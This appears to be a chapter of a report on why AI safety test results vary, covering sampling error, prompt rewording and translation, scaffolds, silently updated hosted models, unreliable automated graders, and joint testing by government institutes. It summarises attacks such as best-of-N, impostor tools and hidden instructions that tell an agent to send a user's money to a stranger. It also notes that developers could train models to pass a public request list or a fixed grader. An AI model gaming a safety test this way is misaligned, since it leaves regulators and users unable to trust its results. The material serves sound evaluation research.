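Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 200 requests, a rate of 10%. If the requests are a random sample of those that matter, the standard deviation of the rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 4 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 14%.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so halving it takes 800 requests and reducing it to 1 point takes about 3,500. When two models with rates near 10% are each tested on 200 requests, the margin on the difference between them is about 6 points. A model that refuses all 200 requests might still have a true compliance rate of 1.5%.

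These margins are large enough to affect published conclusions. Beyer and colleagues calculated that some key results in a 2024 safety paper would have been statistically inconclusive if the paper had used only public sets of requests.

Asking the same 200 requests ten times is not as good as asking 2,000 different ones. The error has two parts, much like the error in a round-robin study, with requests in the place of laboratories:

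variance of the rate = (variance between requests ÷ number of requests) + (variance within requests ÷ total number of answers)

The variance between requests is large if the model nearly always answers some and nearly always refuses others. The variance within requests is large if the model changes its mind about the same one. For a rate of 10%, the two add up to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Suppose 0.06 of this is between requests and 0.03 within them. The margins of error are then:

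- 4.2 points with 200 requests asked once
- 3.5 points with the same 200 requests asked ten times
- 1.3 points with 2,000 different requests asked once.

A regulator could avoid the first part of the error by defining the test as those particular 200 requests. With ten answers to each, the margin of error would then be only 0.8 points. But the result would apply only to the list, and if the list were public, a developer could train its model to refuse exactly those requests.

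A larger set also doesn't help if the requests are badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from one widely cited study. Only one was a request that a model clearly couldn't answer without breaking the OpenAI policy being tested. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a high rate of answers to the ten requests was weak evidence that a model was unsafe.

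### Changing the wording

Researchers first studied the effects of wording and format in tests of ability. Zhou and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found that a model's performance varied widely between prompt formats with the same meaning. Another group responded that year by proposing that evaluators use many prompts and report the whole range of scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reviews similar findings about multiple-choice tests. In one study, changing the order of the options shifted accuracy by 13% to 75%. In another, accuracy dropped by about 25 percentage points when models answered freely instead of choosing from options.

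Zhou and colleagues applied this approach to safety. They wrote each of their 370 harmful requests in five ways: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models answered every version at a temperature of zero. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version. The researchers found no such changes in the repeat test described above, which used only the original wording and covered two of the models.

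The most dangerous version differed between models. Translation into Chinese raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of unsafe answers from 7.6% to 13.5%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 14.9% to 7.8%. None of the four rewordings gave Gemini a higher rate than the original English. Yet 27.8% of the requests drew an unsafe answer from Gemini in at least one version, because it failed on different requests in different versions. Averaging the five rates would have made Gemini look safer than the original test did.

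Rewording also led the models to refuse harmless requests. In a separate set of 250 such requests, between 6% and 18% got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in another version. This suggests that the models are sensitive to wording in general, and that rewording does not simply weaken their safety training.

A statistician can calculate a margin of error for 200 requests drawn at random from a larger collection, but not for the ways to word a request, because nobody has a complete list of them to draw from. The versions in this study were also related, since three of the four rewordings relied on the same Chinese translation software. The study's figures show that wording affects the results, but a sixth or seventh version might have exposed further failures.

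### Changing the test setup

Test results also depend on parts of the setup other than wording. When Beyer and colleagues left out the system message, their attack's success rate fell to 47%, from between 71% and 85%. In another test, on an older model, an error in handling invisible space characters reduced an attack's success rate by 28%.

The method from round-robin studies gives an estimate of how far apart two laboratories' results might be. The five rates with a system message were 71%, 73%, 77%, 78% and 85%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives a difference of about 15 points, so two careful laboratories that each picked a setup of this kind could report 70% and 85% without either making a mistake. The estimate is rough because five setups are few and some of the variation may be chance.

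Models increasingly work inside other software, often called a scaffold or harness, which gives them tools or divides a task into steps. Gringras tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, and scored 60,112 answers. Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point, while the third lowered it by 7.3 points. The third scaffold divides a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the replies. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies were answering a different kind of question.

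In a smaller experiment, Gringras compared multiple-choice and free-answer versions of the same questions. Models scored 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias when they answered freely, and 19.6 points higher on a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Some of the difference may come from the grading rather than the format, because a program read off the multiple-choice answers while a language model graded the free ones.

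Averages across models also hid large differences. With the third scaffold, the sycophancy score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points, while that of Meta's Llama 4 rose by 18.8. A regulator who corrected both scores by the scaffold's average effect would have made at least one of them less accurate. Gringras had used Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software, which might have affected that model's results, but the overall drop of about 7 points remained after excluding the model.

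*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports a much larger effect. An automated attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 2% of requests when the model was tested by itself. When the same model ran inside ChemToolAgent and CACTUS, two systems that equip a model for scientific work, the attack succeeded on 60%. The researchers ran this test once, with 50 requests, but the difference between 1 success and 30 is much too large for the small sample to explain.

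Both figures are correct because they describe different products, as tests of a bare truck chassis and a finished cement truck would. A developer could truthfully report that a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time even if the version some customers use gives them far more often.

### What averaging and a written specification can fix

Evaluators can reduce some of this variation by collecting more answers, and some of it by writing down exactly how to run the test.

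| Source of variation | Effect of more answers | Effect of a fixed specification |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Reduces the error | Makes runs comparable, and identical only with fixed seeds and calculations |
| Batching on servers | Reduces the error if traffic varies between runs | Removes it on matching hardware and software |
| Number of attempts | None | Removes it |
| Choice of requests | Reduces the error only if the requests are new | Removes it for the listed requests |
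| Wording | Covers only the versions tested | Removes it for the specified versions |
| Rest of the setup | None | Removes it for the specified setup |

A specification makes results comparable by narrowing what they cover. A rule requiring a temperature of zero, one attempt and the original English wording would produce very consistent results. It would also miss failures that appear at the higher temperatures many people use, on the tenth attempt or in Chinese.

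A regulator could instead specify several setups and require a model to pass in all of them. That would be closer to real use but more expensive, and the regulator would have to define each setup in advance. NHTSA lost its case against Chrysler in 1998 because its standard did not specify where to put a test block. For a language model, the definition would include the temperature, system message, hidden formatting and any scaffold.

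### When a hosted model changes

All these remedies assume that the model stays the same between tests. Evaluators can be sure of this if they have their own copy of the weights, but many leading models run only on the servers of their developers, who can change the models at any time.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an early study in which the share of code written by OpenAI's GPT-4 that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, though the model's version name did not change. This measure is narrow because a single line of explanation added to the code can stop it from running. But a customer who had tested the model in March would have had no warning that it might fail the same test in June.

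Changes can also be accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. An intermittent fault can make repeated tests give different results, because one test may coincide with it and the next may not.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives an idea of how often companies change the models they host or the software around them. For more than four months, researchers queried 189 hosted models every hour and recorded the probabilities for a single token. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests such a change. The researchers found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the models. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that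 it made changes regularly.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 involved models whose weights are public. A hosting company can alter the software or use a more heavily rounded copy of the weights without changing the model's name. These figures show that a model's name is not enough to identify what an evaluator tested. They do not show that any model became less safe, because one token's probability can shift without affecting how often a model refuses harmful requests.

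*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) separates two questions about a hosted model. The first is which model is answering. A tool called LLMmap can distinguish between 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy, using eight prompts. The second is whether a model with the same name and version number still has the configuration an evaluator tested last month. This is harder to determine because the differences may be small and the company may sincerely regard both configurations as the same model.

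For enforcement, the more important question is whether both tests used the same version of the model. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using. If a regulator measures a success rate of 12% in March and the developer measures 7% in May, the developer's figure may be accurate and still not refute the regulator's. To settle this, both would need to test the March version again. The organiser of a round-robin test keeps spare samples for this purpose, and an evaluator can keep a copy of downloaded weights. With a hosted model, only the company can preserve the version the regulator tested and the software that ran it.

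## Graders that disagree about the same answer (2023 to 2026)

An evaluator who cannot preserve a hosted model can still save its answers. Two laboratories can then grade the same text, so random sampling and changes to the model no longer affect the comparison. Their attack success rates may still differ widely, because the rates depend on what each grader counts as a success.

### Four kinds of grader

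**People** usually provide the reference grades against which researchers compare the other kinds of grader. They are slow and expensive, and some attacks produce 10,000 answers to a single request, so researchers mostly use people to check an automated grader on a few hundred or a few thousand answers.

**Fixed rules** search the answer for set words or patterns, such as common refusals. They need almost no computing power and always give the same result on the same text. But a rule that searches for "I cannot help" will count a refusal worded differently as a successful attack. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) found that fixed rules make up 82% of the built-in graders in Garak, a popular open-source program that attacks a model automatically and reports success rates.

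**Trained classifiers**, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models that developers have trained further on labelled examples to output a verdict like "safe" or "unsafe".

**General models with a rubric** are ordinary chatbot models. The evaluator gives the model the request, the answer and written grading instructions (the rubric), and asks for a verdict. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, credits two 2023 papers with helping to establish this method, one on MT-Bench (a set of test questions) and one on G-Eval (a grading framework). Researchers now often treat the verdicts as direct measurements and report them without correction or a margin of error.

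### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to compare two graders is to count how often they give the same verdict, but this can make them look more consistent than they are when harmful answers are rare. Suppose two graders read the same 100 answers and each flags 10 as harmful, but only five answers are flagged by both. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither flagged, so their agreement is 90%, even though each flagged only half of the answers the other did.

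*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each grader flagged 10% of the answers at random, both would flag 1% (10% × 10%) and both would pass 81% (90% × 90%), so they would agree on 82% by chance. They actually agreed on 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each grader had flagged 50 of the 100 answers and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

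*Krippendorff's alpha* applies the same idea to any number of graders. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, used it to test whether six general models gave the same verdict when an answer was translated. They collected 300 answers to requests for advice or decisions in fields such as finance and translated each into five other languages. When Google's Gemma judged whether these answers were refusals, its verdicts matched across languages 99.89% of the time, but alpha was 0.00. A single "yes" among the 1,800 verdicts would produce exactly these figures. Gemma was consistent, but its verdicts barely varied, so these figures are little evidence of whether it can recognise a refusal.

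The six models also disagreed with each other. Most rated nearly all the advice safe, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of it unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. Their ratings were closer on requests about violence and other obvious harms.

### One set of answers, two verdicts

Kappa does not show which grader is wrong, or in which direction. To find out, an evaluator must test each grader on answers whose correct classification is known and measure two rates. The *catch rate*, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags. The *false-flag rate* is the share of harmless answers that it flags.

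Suppose a model gives 2,000 answers, of which 100 (5%) are truly harmful, and the regulator's limit is 6%. The regulator uses grader A and the developer uses grader B.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 80% |
| False-flag rate | 5% | 1% |
| Harmful answers flagged | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 95 of 1,900 | 19 of 1,900 |
| Reported success rate | 9.3% | 5.0% |
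| Result under a 6% limit | Fail | Pass |

More than half of grader A's flags are mistakes, although it wrongly flags only one harmless answer in 20. Grader B's rate of harmful answers is almost exactly right, but only because the 20 harmful answers it missed nearly cancel its 19 false flags. On a model with more harmful answers, its rate would be too low.

A grader's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its performance in a test. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) checked four graders against 100 answers that people had labelled, half of them harmful. The best, a classifier called WildGuard, was 93% accurate. It caught 98% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless ones. If those rates held for a model that gave harmful answers 5% of the time, WildGuard would flag about 16% of its answers as harmful. The false-flag rate might be lower in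 practice, since many harmless answers are plain refusals that are easy to recognise.

### When the style of an answer changes

Eiras and colleagues then had another model rewrite the 100 answers as bullet points, formal news and stories. People labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels, and the two sets of labels matched in 99% to 100% of cases. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each grader missed.

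| Grader | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The largest increase, 24 percentage points, is only 12 answers, because 50 of the 100 answers were harmful. The figures are therefore rough, but an increase from 6 missed answers to 18 is hard to attribute to chance when the content is the same. Llama Guard missed no more harmful stories than before, but its false-flag rate rose from 12% to 18%.

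A developer could benefit from this without trying to. If one company's model tends to answer in a narrative style and another's in bullet points, the HarmBench classifier would make the first model look safer even if their answers were equally harmful.

### Attacks that find the grader's mistakes

Eiras and colleagues used a standard set of answers. Attacks can distort a model's writing, so real safety tests also include oddly written answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how graders handle these. The study used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set, and ran five attacks on four models with public weights. People then scored the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful.

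The paper gives the number of human labels as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one. The larger figure is correct, since the researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid others to label 4,272, and it matches the conference abstract. The paper also appears to swap the percentages of harmful and harmless answers. The counts are 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 22% were harmful, not 78%.

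On a balanced subset of 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless, four trained graders were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Adjusting how readily a grader flags an answer did not solve the problem, because harmful answers often received no higher scores than harmless ones.

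These results cover only answers that another automated grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged before people labelled them, a limit the title leaves out. The researchers screened the answers to save money, since most attempts end in an obvious refusal. But screening also removed the easy cases, so the four graders would probably be much more accurate on all the answers from a test. The study shows that graders are poor at telling real successes from convincing false alarms, but it cannot show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

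False alarms matter most for an attack called best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a request, collects up to 10,000 answers and keeps the one that a grader scores as most harmful. That answer may be a harmless one that the grader misjudged. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, a model that gave 10,000 harmless answers would still produce about ten apparent successes.

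To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each reported success rate by the grader's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. For example, a reported rate of 80% and a precision of 25% would give a corrected rate of 20%. The paper shows its corrected rates only as bars in a chart, without the values. In its main example, best-of-N falls from the highest success rate of the attacks to the lowest. The correction removes false alarms but does not add back harmful answers the grader missed, so it may make some attacks look weaker than they are.

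### Rules against models

Erez and colleagues at Fujitsu ran 25 categories of attack from Garak on three models and collected about 23,000 answers. To compare rule-based grading with grading by a general model, they scored every answer with both Garak's own graders, which are mostly rules, and xAI's Grok 4.1, which used a general rubric.

The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. In the Misleading category, they disagreed on 97%. Switching graders for that category would have reversed nearly every verdict without any change to the model.

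To find out which method was right, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 grade the answers in those 22 categories again without seeing the earlier verdicts. Grok's verdicts matched GPT-5.2's 89% of the time, and those from Garak's graders matched 72% of the time. Garak's rules did better than Grok in four categories, including one that tests whether a model repeats text from its training data, which a program can check by comparing strings.

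The 89% depends on GPT-5.2 being right. One of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them (kappa 0.85). That is good agreement, but GPT-5.2 flagged ten answers he considered harmless and missed only four he considered harmful. Grok and GPT-5.2 may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would overstate Grok's accuracy.

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for models that use tools, such as programs that read files or run commands. For these models, a rule can check a record of the model's actions instead of searching its wording. Across six attacks on four models, the average success rate was 76.7% when graded by rules and 83.3% when graded by a general model. The researchers ran each of the 30 scenarios once per model under each method, so the gap is eight results out of 120, and some of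 it may be chance.

The average also hides larger differences in both directions. For an attack in which an impostor tool imitates a legitimate one, the rules gave a success rate of 60% for every model, and the general model gave 100%. When an entire server was the impostor, the rules scored the attack on GPT-5.5 at 100% and the general model at 60%. For the impostor tool, the methods partly measured different things. The rule checked whether the tested model had called the tool, while the general model also considered whether the tested model had trusted the result.

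Birhan and colleagues had two general models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, grade the same 1,892 saved records with the same instructions. The models agreed on 84.2% of them. The table shows some of the results.

| Model tested | Success rate, graded by Haiku | Success rate, graded by GPT-5.5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.5% | 35.2% | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.0% | 41.0% | 0.55 |
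| GPT-5.5 | 64.9% | 49.8% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 | 74.1% | 50.5% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.3 | 84.0% | 80.3% | 0.81 |

Haiku reported lower success rates than GPT-5.5 for the two Claude models and higher ones for all seven others. Haiku is itself a Claude model, so it may have been lenient towards its own family, but without human labels nobody can rule out that GPT-5.5 was too harsh on Claude. No single adjustment would make the two graders agree, because Haiku's figure would have to rise by 4 points for Opus and fall by 24 for Llama to match GPT-5.5's.

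### A temperature nobody set

A general model used as a grader also produces its verdict by sampling, so it can give different verdicts on the same answer. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool's code called its grader without specifying a temperature or a seed. The company hosting the grader silently applied its default temperature of 1.0, and borderline answers passed in some runs and failed in others. For some answers, the verdicts split almost evenly over 20 runs.

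Tamba set the temperature to zero, which makes the grader choose the most likely token every time. This helped, but one or two of seven borderline answers still received different verdicts. Because these answers were selected for being borderline, they cannot show how often verdicts change across a whole test. The omission is still serious for a tool whose verdict might decide whether a company can release a model, because someone reading the results would not know that the temperature was 1.0. Anthropic has withdrawn the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so graders that use these models cannot be set to zero.

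Other researchers have found larger effects. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites studies in which graders repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at 1. Li, Sleem and colleagues report in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) that researchers most often set the temperature to 0.1 or 1.0.

An evaluator can reduce this noise by grading each answer several times and taking the most common verdict. If the grader is consistently too strict or too lenient, however, repetition only makes the biased estimate more precise. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports this problem in essay marking, where each model had its own degree of severity, which hardly changed with temperature.

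### Correcting for known errors

If an evaluator knows a grader's error rates, simple arithmetic can remove the bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version for failure rates:

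true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the earlier example, grader A reported 9.25% before rounding. The corrected rate is (9.25 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 5%. Grader B reported 4.95%, which gives (4.95 − 1) ÷ (80 − 1), also 5%. The regulator and the developer would then agree that the model passes.

The evaluator has to estimate the error rates from answers that people have labelled, and small samples make those estimates imprecise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct a grader that compared comments on scientific papers. The grader had wrongly flagged 3 of 94 pairs, a rate of 3.2%, but with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%, which is too wide a range for enforcing a 6% limit. To measure a false-flag rate of 5% to within 1 percentage point, people would have to label about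 1,800 harmless answers.

A larger sample does not help if the error rates change from one model or attack to another. Suppose the regulator takes grader A's rates, measured on one model, and uses them for a second model whose answers read like stories. Assume the second model gives harmful answers 8% of the time and its style lowers the catch rate from 90% to 66%, a drop as large as the one Eiras and colleagues found for the HarmBench classifier. Grader A would report 9.9%. The formula, still using 90%, would correct this to 5.7%, and a model that should fail would pass.

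A much smaller change can cause the opposite mistake, failing a model that should pass. If 5% of a model's answers are harmful and an attack makes its harmless answers look slightly more suspicious, the false-flag rate might rise from 5% to 8%. Grader A would then flag 12.1% of the answers, which the formula would correct to 8.4%, and the model would fail. Changes in the false-flag rate have more effect because most of the answers are harmless.

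Fiedler analysed this problem using the formula's denominator, the catch rate minus the false-flag rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. When 5% of answers are harmful, a 1-point error in the false-flag rate changes the result by 1.1 points if J is 0.85 and by 3.2 points if J is 0.3.

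Fiedler also tested the formula on real answers to exam questions whose correct answers are known. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for a model from Alibaba but 0.09 for a model from Google. When Fiedler applied error rates measured on one model to both, the corrected scores in one biology comparison ranked the more accurate model below the less accurate one, with high apparent confidence. The questions were not about safety, but the formula works the same way whatever the grader is looking for.

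A safer method is to have people label a random sample of answers from every model tested. Suppose they label 5% of one model's sample as harmful. The grader flags 9% of that sample and 10% of all the model's answers, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too few harmful ones. The evaluator adds some or all of the 1-point difference to the 5%, depending on how closely the grader's labels track the human ones. In Fiedler's simulations, a method of this kind remained reliable even with a poor grader. But it requires new human labels for each model, and probably for each attack.

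### Instrument or opinion?

In 1972 the Sixth Circuit required compliance to depend on instrument readings rather than people's subjective opinions. A court could reasonably find that a language model used as a grader meets that requirement or that it does not.

One argument for calling the grader an instrument is that its results are repeatable. If a regulator saves the grader's weights and fixes its instructions, software and order of calculation, it will give identical verdicts on identical answers, which no crash test can do. Anyone with a copy can check the result, and nobody's mood or loyalty on the day affects it. The regulator can also measure the grader's errors against labelled answers. A grader reflects its developers' choices, but a crash-test dummy also reflects its designers' choices, such as how stiff to make the chest. The court objected to the dummy because nobody had specified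 those choices, not because designers had made them.

However, a rubric often requires the kind of judgment that the court wanted to exclude. Claude Haiku labelled financial advice unsafe because a language model should not give it, which is a view about policy. If an inspector had rejected the answers for that reason, a manufacturer's lawyer would have called it an opinion. Storing the opinion in a file makes it repeatable but does not make it a measurement. A rule that required only "a general model with a rubric" would also be as loose as the 1972 dummy specification, since Haiku and GPT-5.5 would both qualify and could score the same model at 74% or 50%.

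The better answer depends on what the grader has to decide. The same court accepted that an inspector's visual check could be objective if it left no room for disagreement. A language model that checks whether a model called a particular tool serves as an instrument, because that question also leaves no room for disagreement. Careful people can disagree about whether advice is "safe" unless the regulator first defines the word closely enough. Judge Miller dissented in 1972 because he thought a test could be objective to a degree, and he might have accepted a grader with a known and modest error rate for either question.

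A regulator could avoid the argument by defining a harmful answer as one that a particular saved grader flags, much as a safety standard defines chest deceleration by the readings of a particular dummy. Laboratories would then agree, but a developer could train its model to write answers that this grader passes, and people might still consider many of them harmful. Fixed rules satisfy the 1972 definition most easily, but in Garak's Misleading category they matched the reference verdicts only 2% of the time.

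### Attempts to improve graders

Researchers have tried to make the grader's task easier, to combine several graders and to write better instructions.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* comes with two reference sets based on its human labels. ReliableBench contains the 41 requests, out of 100, whose answers the graders classified most accurately. Restricting a test to these requests raises average accuracy to 70%, from a figure that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The graders still misclassify, on average, three in ten answers that had already passed through StrongREJECT. ReliableBench also leaves out the requests that are hardest to judge, and a model could be dangerous in those areas. The other set, JudgeStressTest, has 971 answers that at most one of the four graders classified correctly. It is more useful for checking a new grader than for testing a model.

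Several graders voting together should make fewer mistakes than one, provided their mistakes are independent. If three graders are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote will be wrong only 2.8% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time when they all misjudge the same answers. The evidence suggests that shared mistakes are common. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, graders were sometimes almost unanimous about the answers to a request and still disagreed with the human labels. In one case, when three of the four graders were wrong, the fourth was right only 17% of the time. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three general models was 88.1% accurate, slightly worse than the 89.3% of the best one alone.

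*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that a panel of strong models, chosen to offset each other's biases, was much less affected by irrelevant wording than single graders were. But when the panel compared two answers, their order and any apologies in them still influenced its choice.

**Narrower rubrics** have had mixed results. RAND, an American research institute, compared several ways of instructing a model to grade. Giving it one complete rubric worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points, and in several cases the model was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. Graders can also disagree despite detailed instructions. Birhan and colleagues told their graders to trust the record of the tested model's actions over its own account, and to give it the benefit of the doubt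 in unclear cases, but Haiku and GPT-5.5 still disagreed on a quarter of Llama's results.

Choosing a different grader for each kind of question has worked better. Erez and colleagues replaced Garak's graders with Grok one category at a time, starting where it improved accuracy most. The first few replacements raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% and added only 15 cents to the cost of a test. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements and fell slightly when they replaced the rest, because Garak's rules were better at some of the remaining tasks.

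## First attempts at common tests and accredited testing for AI (2024 to 2026)

Several laboratories have to run the same test on the same model to learn whether they get the same result. One evaluator can't learn this by repeating the test many times or checking its grader carefully. AI's closest equivalent to such a round-robin study is a series of joint exercises by government institutes. Nine countries and the European Union formed a network for this work in November 2024.

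These institutes have one advantage over crash-test laboratories, because they can all test exact copies of the same model when its weights are public.

### Three institutes and a mathematics test

In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, a large model with public weights, on standard sets of questions. Their report, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, gives the most detail on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems in mathematics.

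All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. Singapore's first result was 89.9% correct, compared with 94.8% for the British and 96.4% for the Americans. The teams then exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software extracted the final number from the text differently. After they aligned these details, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

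The margins of error that the British and Americans had published, 0.6 and 0.5 points, did not reflect this problem. They are about as large as chance alone would produce on a test of some 1,300 questions, and they exclude the effects of any differences between laboratories.

Treated as a small round robin, the three scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points at first and 0.9 after the correction. Multiplying by 2.8, as in a precision study, means that two laboratories would normally differ by up to about 9.5 points before the correction and 2.4 after. Three laboratories are too few for either figure to be reliable, but the improvement came from correcting two details that the teams had not agreed on beforehand.

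The first figure matters more for enforcement. The three teams met every week and debugged the code together. ISO's rule against extra coaching would forbid this in a precision study, and a company disputing a regulator's result could not count on that much help.

In a second test, on reading comprehension, the institutes deliberately varied the prompts. The American institute spent extra time improving its prompts, and the model scored 82.7 with them, compared with 77.5 with Singapore's and 73.3 with Britain's. Much of that gap presumably reflects how hard each team tried to get good answers. The participants concluded that small differences in method can have large effects, and discussed registering their methods before future tests.

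None of these tests measured harmful answers. The next exercise did.

### Ten languages, tested mostly in Singapore

For the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, Singapore tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's 699 English prompts, which covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override the model's instructions. The participating institutes translated the full set into some languages and only part of it into others. A language model graded the answers, and people at the institutes then checked the grades.

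Japan reran the Japanese test and Australia reran the Mandarin one, both with Singapore's test settings, to see whether running the models on different systems changed the results. This was a small round robin on harmful output, but the main findings do not include a comparison of the laboratories' results. Vij and colleagues say only that repeated runs, three in English and two in Japanese, were "sufficiently consistent", and give no figure.

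In the joint findings, at least one model gave acceptable answers to about 50% of the instruction attacks in Japanese. Japan's own chapter reports that such attacks succeeded 63.7% of the time against one model, which would leave about 36% of answers acceptable. The first figure comes from human grades and the second apparently from automated ones, possibly from a different run. The gap could therefore be due to the grader, the run or the laboratory, which suggests why a comparison would have been useful.

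Japan's chapter also compares the automated grader with human graders on 400 answers from each model. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, answers the grader also flagged | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable rate according to people | 20.3% | 7.5% |
| Unacceptable rate according to the grader | 10.3% | 2.8% |

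The grader never flagged an answer that people accepted, but it missed about half of the unacceptable answers from the first model and nearly two-thirds of those from the second. Across the exercise, its most common mistake was to pass answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The annotators could see the grader's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, so its real error rate could be higher.

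Translation can change a test item, a problem that crash laboratories do not have. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used a neutral word for copying. The law can also change the correct grade. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. It noted that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for misuse because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired.

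In the same exercise, the British institute tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks, and other members studied the institute's records. Everyone used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) concluded that a common format had saved time and that members needed better rubrics to control subjective grading. Because only one laboratory ran the test, the exercise could not show how much results differ between laboratories.

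### Agents that use tools

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a command line. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on its two halves in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

Singapore led the half of the testing that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but exposed the agent to a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. The better agent behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average and the other in 23%. Two automated graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

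France and Korea also ran tests, but changed something each time. France used a different model and tried new instructions for the grader. Korea varied the temperature and the size of the model. Such experiments can show what affects a score, but not whether another laboratory would get the same score as Singapore.

Even for the same set of records, Canada's chapter gives the better agent's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while France's gives 60%. One chapter may have left out the tasks that annotators could not classify, so a written method also has to define which tasks count in the denominator.

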